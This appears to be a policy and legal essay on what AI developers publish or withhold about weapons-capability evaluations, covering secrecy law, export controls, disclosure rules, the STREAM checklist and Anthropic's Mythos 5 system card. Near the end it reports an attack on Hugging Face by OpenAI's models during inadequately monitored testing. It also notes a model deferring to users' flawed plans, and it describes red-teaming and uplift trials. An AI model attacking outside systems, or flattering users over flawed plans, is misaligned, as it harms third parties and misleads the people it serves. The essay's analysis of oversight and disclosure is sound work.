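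Publishing a warning about nuclear risk may also create legal trouble for a developer. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could treat a developer's public statements about CBRN risk as evidence that it had "reason to believe" its model's answers would cause injury. California and New York now require large developers to publish documents on this subject. Zhang and Henderson's suggestion is speculative, since no court appears to have applied the Atomic Energy Act to an AI model.

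### The Progressive case

The main court decision on privately produced nuclear information concerns a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist, wrote it for *The Progressive* after interviewing scientists and government employees. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine from printing it. Much of the information was already public, but the government argued that pieces of information that are harmless separately can be hazardous together, and that the article revealed "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

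Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a full trial. He doubted that the article amounted to a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a weapon takes a large industry and many specialists. But he thought that wrongly allowing publication could do irreversible harm, whereas wrongly blocking it would restrict free speech for a time.

The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to suppress nuclear information that a citizen worked out from public sources.

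Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the decision does not bind other courts, but still see a "high chance" of liability for a developer whose model outputs such information. That is too confident, because the decision was one judge's temporary order in a case that ended before any higher court could review it. It shows that a court might side with the government, but not that most would.

The government has also rarely used the power against private work. The newsletter Secrecy News first described the classification of SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers, as the only known case. It corrected this after an Energy Department official recalled at least one more, also involving laser separation. A developer's lawyers would still be unwise to rely on this record, because the penalties include long prison terms.

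### What the public learns from government nuclear tests

A developer can avoid some of these problems by letting cleared officials do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

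The two organisations did publish some information about a safeguard. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development, written so that Anthropic's staff could lawfully read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. To test it without exposing government secrets or users' conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

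These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning (0.038 / 0.052), whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. After deploying the classifier, Anthropic found false alarms in conversations about news from the Middle East.

More importantly, the figures describe a filter, not how much nuclear help Claude could give without it, which is what a weapons evaluation measures. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that a classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The Morland and Phillips cases are evidence against that argument, because both men worked from public sources and still alarmed the government. But she may be right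 that Claude had little dangerous knowledge to protect. Outsiders cannot tell, because the test results that would settle the question are secret.

A developer that tests without the government can publish its results but learns less. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI concluded that the model, with its safeguards on, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited what it could assess, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. Because OpenAI disclosed the main weakness of its conclusion, readers can make better use of it than of a confident claim about a secret test.

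Other federal testing is also confidential, though not always because of secrecy law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework that August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even confirm that a company took part. A company that stays silent about such a test may be keeping a promise rather than obeying a secrecy law, and the EU Code treats the two differently.

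### When an evaluation file counts as an export

US export controls can also apply to chemical and biological evaluation files. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Department of Commerce enforces, cover "technology" as well as goods. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use listed items, which include certain pathogens, toxins, chemical ingredients and laboratory equipment. Emailing such information to Brussels is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign employee in California (a "deemed export"). The State Department has separate rules for military technical data, including data on chemical and biological agents adapted for war.

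Most of an evaluation report should fall outside these controls. Nobody could learn how to produce a pathogen from a score of 62 out of 100, the time the experts had, or the hours spent on elicitation. Someone might learn how to produce a listed toxin from a correct and specific answer about it, and whether the developer needs a licence to share that answer depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. Sending it to a regulator in Brussels is a fairly easy case, because EU countries coordinate their chemical and biological export controls with the United States, but the developer would still have to check whether it needs a licence.

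The regulations do not apply to unclassified technology that is already "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance in a library or on an open website. A developer therefore needs no licence to send the AI Office an answer copied from a journal article. The exemption is less clear when a model combines ten published facts into a method that nobody has published, and a cautious lawyer would treat the method as new information.

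Sending an unpublished answer to the AI Office in confidence is more careful than posting it online, but the exclusion for published information can make it legally harder. A confidential submission is not publication, so the developer may need a licence for it, but would not need one under these regulations to post the same answer on its website. The exclusion does not mean that publication is safe, and it does not cover Restricted Data, which can remain legally secret even when the facts are public.

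The bird flu papers showed how uncertain such exclusions are. The Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He obtained one under protest and challenged the requirement. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the exemptions for basic research and public information did not cover the paper. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemptions applied.

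Commerce has applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including those Anthropic employs, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce also authorised release to specific trusted partners. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce relied on a power to control emerging technologies. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog disputes the legal basis, arguing that the controls apply when someone releases controlled information, and a model's future answers do not exist yet.

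The letter concerned models, not evaluation files. But a foreign regulator needs access to a model to test it, so a letter of this kind could block the test even if the regulator had every page of the report. Just Security notes that Commerce may also "inform" a company in confidence that an activity needs a licence because it may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. A developer could receive such an instruction about a biological answer key, and the public would not know why the answers were missing.

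### How the disclosure rules make room for other secrecy

Both state laws let a developer redact published documents to comply with other federal or state law, which clearly covers classified results. The developer must still describe what it removed as far as it safely can, and a sentence such as "we removed the results of a government nuclear test because federal law classifies them" will usually be harmless. The duty to keep the unredacted text for five years is harder to apply. The developer has no detailed results to keep unless the NNSA shared them, in which case it needs an approved facility to store them.

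Under section 5(d), SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. This exemption goes further than redaction because it can suspend the duty to publish or explain anything on the point in conflict, and it doesn't require the information to be classified or even sensitive.

Suppose a testing contract with CAISI forbids the developer to disclose the government's results. The developer could leave those results out of its transparency report, but it would still have to summarise its own tests, since it can do that without breaking the contract. If the contract also forbade it to mention that the test took place, it presumably wouldn't have to explain the omission either. It could not claim that the government had found no problems if it had, because the developer can keep the results confidential without making a false statement.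 The word "strictly" supports this narrow reading, but no court has interpreted it. It is also unclear whether every informal testing agreement is a "contract".

Developers could abuse the clause, because it doesn't bar them from asking for broad confidentiality terms in a federal contract and then relying on them. They also don't have to tell Cal OES when they do. The Legislature could reduce this risk by requiring developers to report, in confidence, which duties a federal contract prevents them from meeting.

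The exception in the European Commission's Code is narrower. Measure 7.7 allows redactions in the AI Office's copy of a Model Report only if they are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The wording does not limit this to European laws, so on a plain reading American classification law qualifies. A private confidentiality agreement does not, so a contract that excuses a developer from publishing something in California may not excuse it from disclosing the same information to the AI Office. A political request does not qualify either. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes one such request, in which the White House demanded an American review before British testers get new OpenAI and Anthropic models.

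Export controls are harder to classify because they serve national security, among other aims, but require a licence rather than secrecy. The best reading is that a developer should apply for the licence and redact the controlled passage unless and until Commerce grants it.

Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the Safety and Security Framework, with no national-security exception. Developers should therefore keep classified thresholds out of that document. Those that use one public document for several regimes already have to do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code.

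### One American developer's report to Brussels

Suppose an American signatory is testing a new model. Its staff run the earlier benchmark of 100 biology questions and ask the model nuclear questions drawn from public textbooks. The NNSA then runs a classified nuclear test and lets the developer repeat only the finding that the model gives no significant help.

| Part of the file | What the AI Office receives | How firm the legal reasoning is |
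| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology scores and test conditions | Everything | The Code's text is clear, and export controls very probably don't apply |
| Five random biology questions and answers | All five, perhaps after a licence | The Code clearly requires them; whether a licence is necessary depends on each answer |
| The developer's own nuclear test | Probably everything, after a check with the Department of Energy | Inference: no court has decided whether such answers can be Restricted Data |
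| The NNSA's classified results | The one approved sentence | Settled that the developer may not send classified results; the Code's exception fits on a plain reading |
| Who ran the classified test, and with what access to the model | Probably a description, unless that is classified too | Inference from the Code's rules on outside evaluators |

The AI Office can then question the biology result, ask for 25 more samples and look for errors in the answer key. On nuclear risk, it has a conclusion it cannot check, although the Code requires a "detailed justification" for accepting the risk. The developer can partly make up for this by reporting which version of the model the NNSA tested, for how long, and whether the safeguards were off. It can also run unclassified proxy tests and send the full results.

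This loss is easier to accept for nuclear weapons than it would be for biological ones. Someone with a good bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. Phillips said he designed his bomb to show the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium. Many dangerous biological materials are much easier to obtain or make, so a lack of knowledge plays a larger part in stopping people from building a biological weapon. A regulator therefore has more to lose from missing a biological result.

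The AI Office could get the NNSA's findings only from the US government. The EU and the United States have had an agreement since 2007 on protecting the classified information they exchange, but the Atomic Energy Act sets separate, stricter rules for transferring Restricted Data to foreign governments. The US government, not the developer, would have to decide that informing a European regulator was worth the effort.

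## What developers have published and withheld

Few of the details missing from published weapons evaluations appear to be ones the law forbids developers to reveal. Developers have left out harmless facts, such as the number of questions in a test or human experts' scores on it. Readers need a list of what a good report contains to distinguish details withheld because they are dangerous from those simply left out.

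### The STREAM checklist

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM (ChemBio), a list of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of AI models' chemical and biological ability. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting its minimum, and nothing otherwise. The three lead authors each drafted a version, building on an older checklist by another member of the team, and merged the drafts. They then revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two real reports with a near-final version, to see whether their scores would be similar.

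| Group | Criteria | What the report should contain | Specific allowance for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test bears on, the scores that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer | Dangerous parts of the sample |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers | Parts of the prompt for grading software |
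| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards and the techniques used | Ways past safeguards and other sensitive techniques, if an outside party sees them |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions | None |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and test conditions, or a reason for having none | None |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements | None |

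At most 23 of the criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its grading software.

McCaslin and colleagues say three criteria are likely to create information or attention hazards: the sample question, the attempts to get round safeguards, and the elicitation techniques. The other 25 should usually be safe to meet in public. That figure slightly overstates how easy openness is, because the team had already reworded or dropped criteria that experts considered sensitive. The team also lets developers claim a hazard under any other criterion if they have good reason. But its examples of hazardous details are how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out a critical step of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A developer can report how many questions it asked without revealing any of these.

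McCaslin and colleagues also give an example of careful redaction. In their invented sample answer, a note in place of the missing text says that four steps of a procedure, about 600 words in all, have been removed. Readers can tell how long and detailed the answer was without learning what it contained. In another invented example, the developer has no human comparison because its test material falls under export controls, and it explains that getting a technology control plan approved would have taken six to twelve months.

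STREAM covers only benchmarks, so it is a poor guide to expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, which often provide better evidence. It also measures the reporting of a test rather than its quality, so a developer could get full marks for a useless test that it described fully.

### Three reports from before SB 53

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the STREAM checklist to score reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed and before SB 53 took effect. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored independently, and then all three settled disagreements together. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value, but they sent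 the results to the companies and considered any objections.

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight, but no single report came close to 16. None met the remaining seven. In the o3 report, the best-described test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another test met only 8 of 22. The best results in the other two reports were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

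Information hazards could explain why developers left out sample questions and elicitation methods, though Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI safely published a partly redacted question in 2024. It is much harder to think of a safety reason for leaving out which results would have changed the conclusion, since a developer can describe those as scores.

The Gemini report is the clearest case of a developer leaving out important information that was safe to publish. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test. The expert scores were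 already public, so leaving them out could not have protected anyone.

A published score can also mislead readers who don't know enough about the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, when asked to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that built the test, later required the models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Nobody could have seen that improvement from the published score, though OpenAI can't be blamed for not following SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published after the o3 report.

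These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared developers' reporting. It rated the level of detail high for Claude Opus 4 and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and listed no chemical or biological evaluations for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Nobody seems to have published a later STREAM scoring, so it is unclear how much difference SB 53 has made.

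### What one 2026 report added

The weapons section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, is an example of a fairly full report under SB 53. The table compares it with the three earlier reports on points that Reed and colleagues examined.

| Detail | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample question | No | No | No | No |
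| Expert scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labelled confidence interval on that test | No | No | Yes | None in the text |
| Elicitation | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Time limits, tools and number of attempts for the newer tests |
| What would have changed the conclusion | No concrete conditions | No concrete conditions | No concrete conditions | Thresholds for single tests, but no rule for combining them |

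Anthropic described its newer tests much better than its older ones, for which it referred readers to previous system cards. STREAM gives no credit for such references because it requires the details to be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to assemble them from several documents.

Anthropic's new card, for Mythos 5, also reports expert red-teaming in chemistry and a trial with chemists. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 edition recorded no chemical evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

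Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, and periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models and safeguards together. In the June card, it published test results but left a fuller discussion of its safeguards against novel weapons, and of the remaining risk, to a forthcoming Risk Report. Part of the argument about what the results meant was therefore not public when the model was released.

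### Marked cuts and silent omissions

The weapons section of the Mythos 5 card contains no marked redactions and no note that Anthropic removed anything for safety. Anthropic does acknowledge gaps elsewhere in the card. For instance, its argument that the model has not greatly sped up AI research relies partly on internal measurements that it says "are not published".

Anthropic may have cut nothing from the weapons section. It could have written a summary without hazardous details from the start, which the state laws seem to allow without any explanation. Readers therefore can't tell why a detail is missing. For example, Anthropic doesn't state how many experts took part in its red-teaming. It may have considered the number sensitive or unimportant, or not thought of including it.

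A general warning that details may be withheld helps readers very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 72% for transparency and quotes an earlier policy in which the company promises to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Readers of that policy know that any document might omit something, but not which documents do or what kind of information is missing.

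Anthropic explains in the card that two of its tests use unpublished biological sequences so that the model cannot have seen the answers in training. This is a plausible reason, other than safety, for keeping some test material private.

Unannounced changes to a published document are another kind of omission. Anthropic lists its corrections at the front of the card, including one that credits an outside group's work on the virology test. *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks.

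### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to the public, with filters that restrict its help in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to a small number of vetted partners.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a new weapon.

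Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These statements are compatible because the CB-2 threshold concerns replacing experts, not helping them. A state weapons programme with good biologists could work faster and succeed more often with the model's help, yet still need a world-leading specialist for a crucial step. Danger could therefore increase greatly without the threshold being crossed, and a reader who saw only "threshold not crossed" would get a false sense of safety. Because Anthropic published the definition and its estimate of uplift together, readers can see that the conclusion does not rule out such an increase.

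The table shows how much of Anthropic's main evidence readers can check.

| Evidence | Direction | What readers can see | What readers cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise with biologists | For crossing CB-2 | The teams, the time limit, the outcome, and the graders' estimate of time saved | The teams' scores, the plans and the full marking scheme |
| Prediction test on a harmless virus | For crossing CB-2 | The number of sequences, five test conditions, and the results of repeated attempts | The sequences |
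| Experts' praise | For crossing CB-2 | A summary of strengths | The number of experts, their separate ratings and the transcripts |
| Lack of original ideas | Against | A summary of the experts' views | How many agreed, and the examples behind their views |
| Poor strategic judgement | Against | A summary of the experts' views | How many agreed, and the examples behind their views |
| Weaker performance in real work than in tests | Against | Anthropic's general experience, mainly from software | Any measurement in biology |

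The exercise with biologists was Anthropic's strongest evidence for crossing CB-2. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams did better than every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

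If team rankings were due to luck alone, at least two generalist teams would finish above all the specialists one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). That result would be rarer if the specialists still had a clear advantage, so it gives some support to Anthropic's view that the model made up for missing expertise. But Anthropic describes no comparison teams without the model, so a reader can't tell whether the specialists would have had an advantage on this task without it.

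The choice of test also affects what a developer can publish. Because the task in this exercise was defensive, Anthropic could describe it in some detail without giving attackers a plan. An exercise with the same design but a weapon as its goal would have been far harder to report.

In a separate trial on new chemical agents, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no individual scores. With groups this small, a one-sided rank test would be significant at the 5% level only if the model's users scored higher in at least 19 of the 21 possible pairings. It's therefore unclear whether Anthropic means statistically significant or just large. Publishing the ten scores anonymously would resolve this and be of almost no use to an attacker.

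The evidence that the model has not crossed CB-2 is mostly expert opinion, while most of the quantitative evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The experts found that the model was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced anything they considered new. It also tended to accept the user's plan, even after noticing flaws in it. These are serious weaknesses for someone trying to develop a novel weapon, but Anthropic's conclusion depends on how serious they are, which is the part readers are least able to check.

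Anthropic also makes a weaker argument, that getting the best scientific work out of a model usually takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and repeated attempts. This is a good reason to doubt that a beginner could do it, but CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which can hire people with those skills. Anthropic also expects that better software and prompting could fix some of the faults its experts found, such as invented citations.

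Anthropic admits it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so some designs that impressed the experts might fail and some that they criticised might work. Publishing the designs would be dangerous and would not remove this uncertainty.

The results for CB-1 are easier to follow, and less depends on them. On the virology test the model scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. On two longer tasks it scored 0.77 and 0.91, against a benchmark of 0.80. The 0.77 was slightly worse than the previous model's score, which Anthropic attributes to shorter answers that skipped steps that earn marks. Readers can't check this without the marking scheme, but the explanation makes the model look more dangerous than the score alone does, so Anthropic had little reason to invent it. Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway.

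Anthropic says it may give less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place, because its overall assessment then depends less on the answer. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it gives the public less evidence about models that may have crossed the threshold, when the quality of the safeguards matters most.

Anthropic published some details beyond what the industry's own guidance would suggest. It listed the kinds of work in which experts found the model strong or weak, although the Frontier Model Forum would restrict detailed expert interpretation to trusted networks. An attacker could use such a list to judge when to trust the model, but this one is general enough that the added risk is probably small. Anthropic also wrote that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unprotected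 biological abilities, for instance by stealing its weights, but it did not describe how a state might do this. Disclosing this creates some attention hazard, but states presumably knew already that the weights were worth stealing, and the public learned of an important weakness.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but it still added filters that restrict the model's use for advanced biological research. If the conclusion was wrong, the filters would reduce the danger from public access, but not from theft of the model.

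### How far outsiders got with the public evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the next model, Mythos 5.1, and held the one about CB-2 "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines that judgement using only published evidence. Like Anthropic, it concludes that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but it finds the evidence thin. According to the post, the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

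They also suspect weak elicitation in a test where the model designs RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and a million tokens (units of text). The writers value those tokens at $50 and a human researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so the human's time cost 6 to 15 times as much. Their own estimate of the difference in resources is 2 to 10 times. Money is a rough way to compare a person with a program, but the basic worry is reasonable, since models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget.

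According to the June card, Anthropic also ran the RNA test with a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts for the model to learn from. Mythos 5 improved on three of the four measures. This fits the suspicion that the standard test understates the model's ability, although the earlier attempts may have helped more than the extra time and tokens did.

This criticism was possible only because Anthropic had published the time and token limits, which do not help anyone build a weapon. The post could say much less about the expert opinions, beyond asking for more experts and an independent check.

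Outside evaluators sometimes publish results themselves. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. It reported that the model exceeded all expert human scores on its question benchmarks and also did well on agent tasks, although those results were less conclusive. SecureBio disclosed the dates of access and the state of the filters, which readers need to interpret the scores. Because SecureBio specialises in biosecurity, its decision to publish is some evidence that results at this level of detail are safe to share.

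Comparing developers is harder because they define their thresholds differently. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta evaluates a coding model against two outcomes. CB1 covers medium-impact chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 covers high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. Anthropic's CB-2 depends instead on whether a model can replace rare experts in developing a new weapon. A model could therefore reach one company's second threshold and not the other's. If either company had redacted its definitions, readers would probably have assumed the labels meant the same thing.

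### Complaints and enforcement

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 was about cybersecurity, but it shows how a dispute over a weapons threshold might go. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model, including some against deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

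*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

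OpenAI's explanation also raises the legal question of when a clarification counts as a change. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the change and a justification. If it can instead "clarify" the framework in a system card when it releases a model, it could loosen a commitment just when the commitment starts to matter. But a real clarification is not a change, and to tell the two apart, a court would need to know what OpenAI originally meant.

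The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI's framework was public and specific enough to compare with what the company had done. A developer that redacted its biological threshold or described it vaguely would be much safer from such complaints. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. In his summary, a company has to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it until the plan is changed.

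Outside groups can complain but cannot sue a developer under the disclosure rules. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can seek penalties under the Act for missing or false disclosures. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on, or even confirm, potential or ongoing investigations. A complaint can therefore go without a public answer for a long time, whether or not the office is investigating.

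Since then, the most serious official action has been over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In August, 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The state attorneys general's letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

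California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged the company had "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His office accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments.

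The lawsuit is about how OpenAI tested its models, not about its reports on weapons risk, but it shows that an attorney general can challenge misleading safety claims under ordinary consumer law as well as SB 53. Consumer law could matter when a weapons report meets the low minimum of a "summary" but misleads readers. No attorney general is publicly known to have penalised a developer over such a report, so developers don't yet know how much they can leave out before someone objects.

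## Does public accountability require the hazardous details?

Developers could publish much more about their weapons evaluations without helping an attacker, as the gaps in existing reports show. It is harder to decide whether to publish details that would help an attacker but would also let outsiders check a developer's claims, such as the names of the laboratory techniques at which a model excels.

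Few people want to publish everything or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues want much fuller reports, but they advise developers to leave out hazardous details. Developers would instead show those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would publish high-level results and keep many methods within trusted networks. Some biosecurity researchers favour stricter secrecy in their own field. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, has argued for years that scientists should not identify new viruses that could cause a pandemic, because thousands of people could make one from a published genetic sequence. He was writing about virus research, but a biological answer key raises a similar worry.

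Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute distrust secrecy because a company that keeps its tests secret can claim to have removed a danger, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the danger existed.

Companies can also use the language of hazards for commercial purposes. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to detailed technical documentation partly because of "information hazards". But its examples are trade secrets, figures that readers might misinterpret, and confusion among companies that build on the models. It doesn't explain how any of these details would help an attacker.

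### Worst-case accident reports from chemical plants

American law has dealt with a similar conflict. In 1984 a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people. In 1990, after further accidents in the United States, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require risk management plans from plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals. The public could read these plans.

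Each plan includes a worst-case analysis. The plant assumes that it releases the largest amount of a chemical held in any one vessel or pipe. It estimates how far the harm would spread and how many people live within that distance, and reports whether there are schools or hospitals there. It doesn't estimate how likely the accident is. About 15,000 plants filed these plans.

The EPA planned to put all the plants' risk management plans on the internet, including their worst-case analyses. For many plants, preparing the analysis and publishing the plan were the only significant new duties, because the agency was relying partly on public pressure to make plants safer. The FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone could anonymously search the plans for the most damaging target. The EPA agreed to keep the worst-case analyses offline, but officials then worried that the Freedom of Information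 Act would force the agency to release them electronically anyway.

The U.S. *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted the analyses from that law for at least a year. During that year, the government had to assess how much posting them online would increase the risk of crime and how much disclosing them would improve safety, then write a rule that minimised both the crime and safety risks. The Department of Justice assessed the risk of crime, and the EPA assessed the safety benefits.

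The Department of Justice (2000) concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause a chemical release was "real and credible", and that the analyses would offer "one-stop shopping" for targets. It was most worried about anonymous access to the analyses. Nobody had caused such a release at an American plant, but the police had stopped two plots in the previous two years, and attackers in Bosnia had used explosives to release chemicals from industrial sites. The department sorted the contents of the analyses into three groups, which are described in the proposed rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (EPA and Department of Justice, 2000). The table adds the nearest equivalent of each in a weapons evaluation.

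| Contents of the analysis | The department's view | Public access under the rule | Nearest equivalent in a weapons evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How far the harm would spread, and who lives there | Most useful, because it lets an attacker compare targets | Reading rooms | Scores for each named technique |
| The chemical, the quantity, and how the release would happen | Less useful, but still an appreciable risk | Mostly reading rooms | The model's answers |
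| Safety systems that would limit the release | Least likely to help, or already public | Internet | Safeguards and their gaps |

The benefits of disclosure were easier to document. The EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) counted about 1,900 serious accidents at these plants over five years. They killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or shelter indoors. The EPA had no direct evidence that publishing worst-case analyses would prevent accidents, so it looked at the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the chemicals that factories emit. Reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%, so emissions per unit of production fell by about 55%.

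Much of that fall could have had other causes, such as new pollution rules and cheaper technology. The EPA therefore compared factories that newspapers had named as the worst polluters with other factories, and found that the named ones had cut their emissions more. That is better evidence, but factories with unusually high emissions probably had more easy cuts to make. The EPA replied that even factories with fairly low emissions cut more if they had received bad press. Publicity probably had some effect, though the comparison can't show how much.

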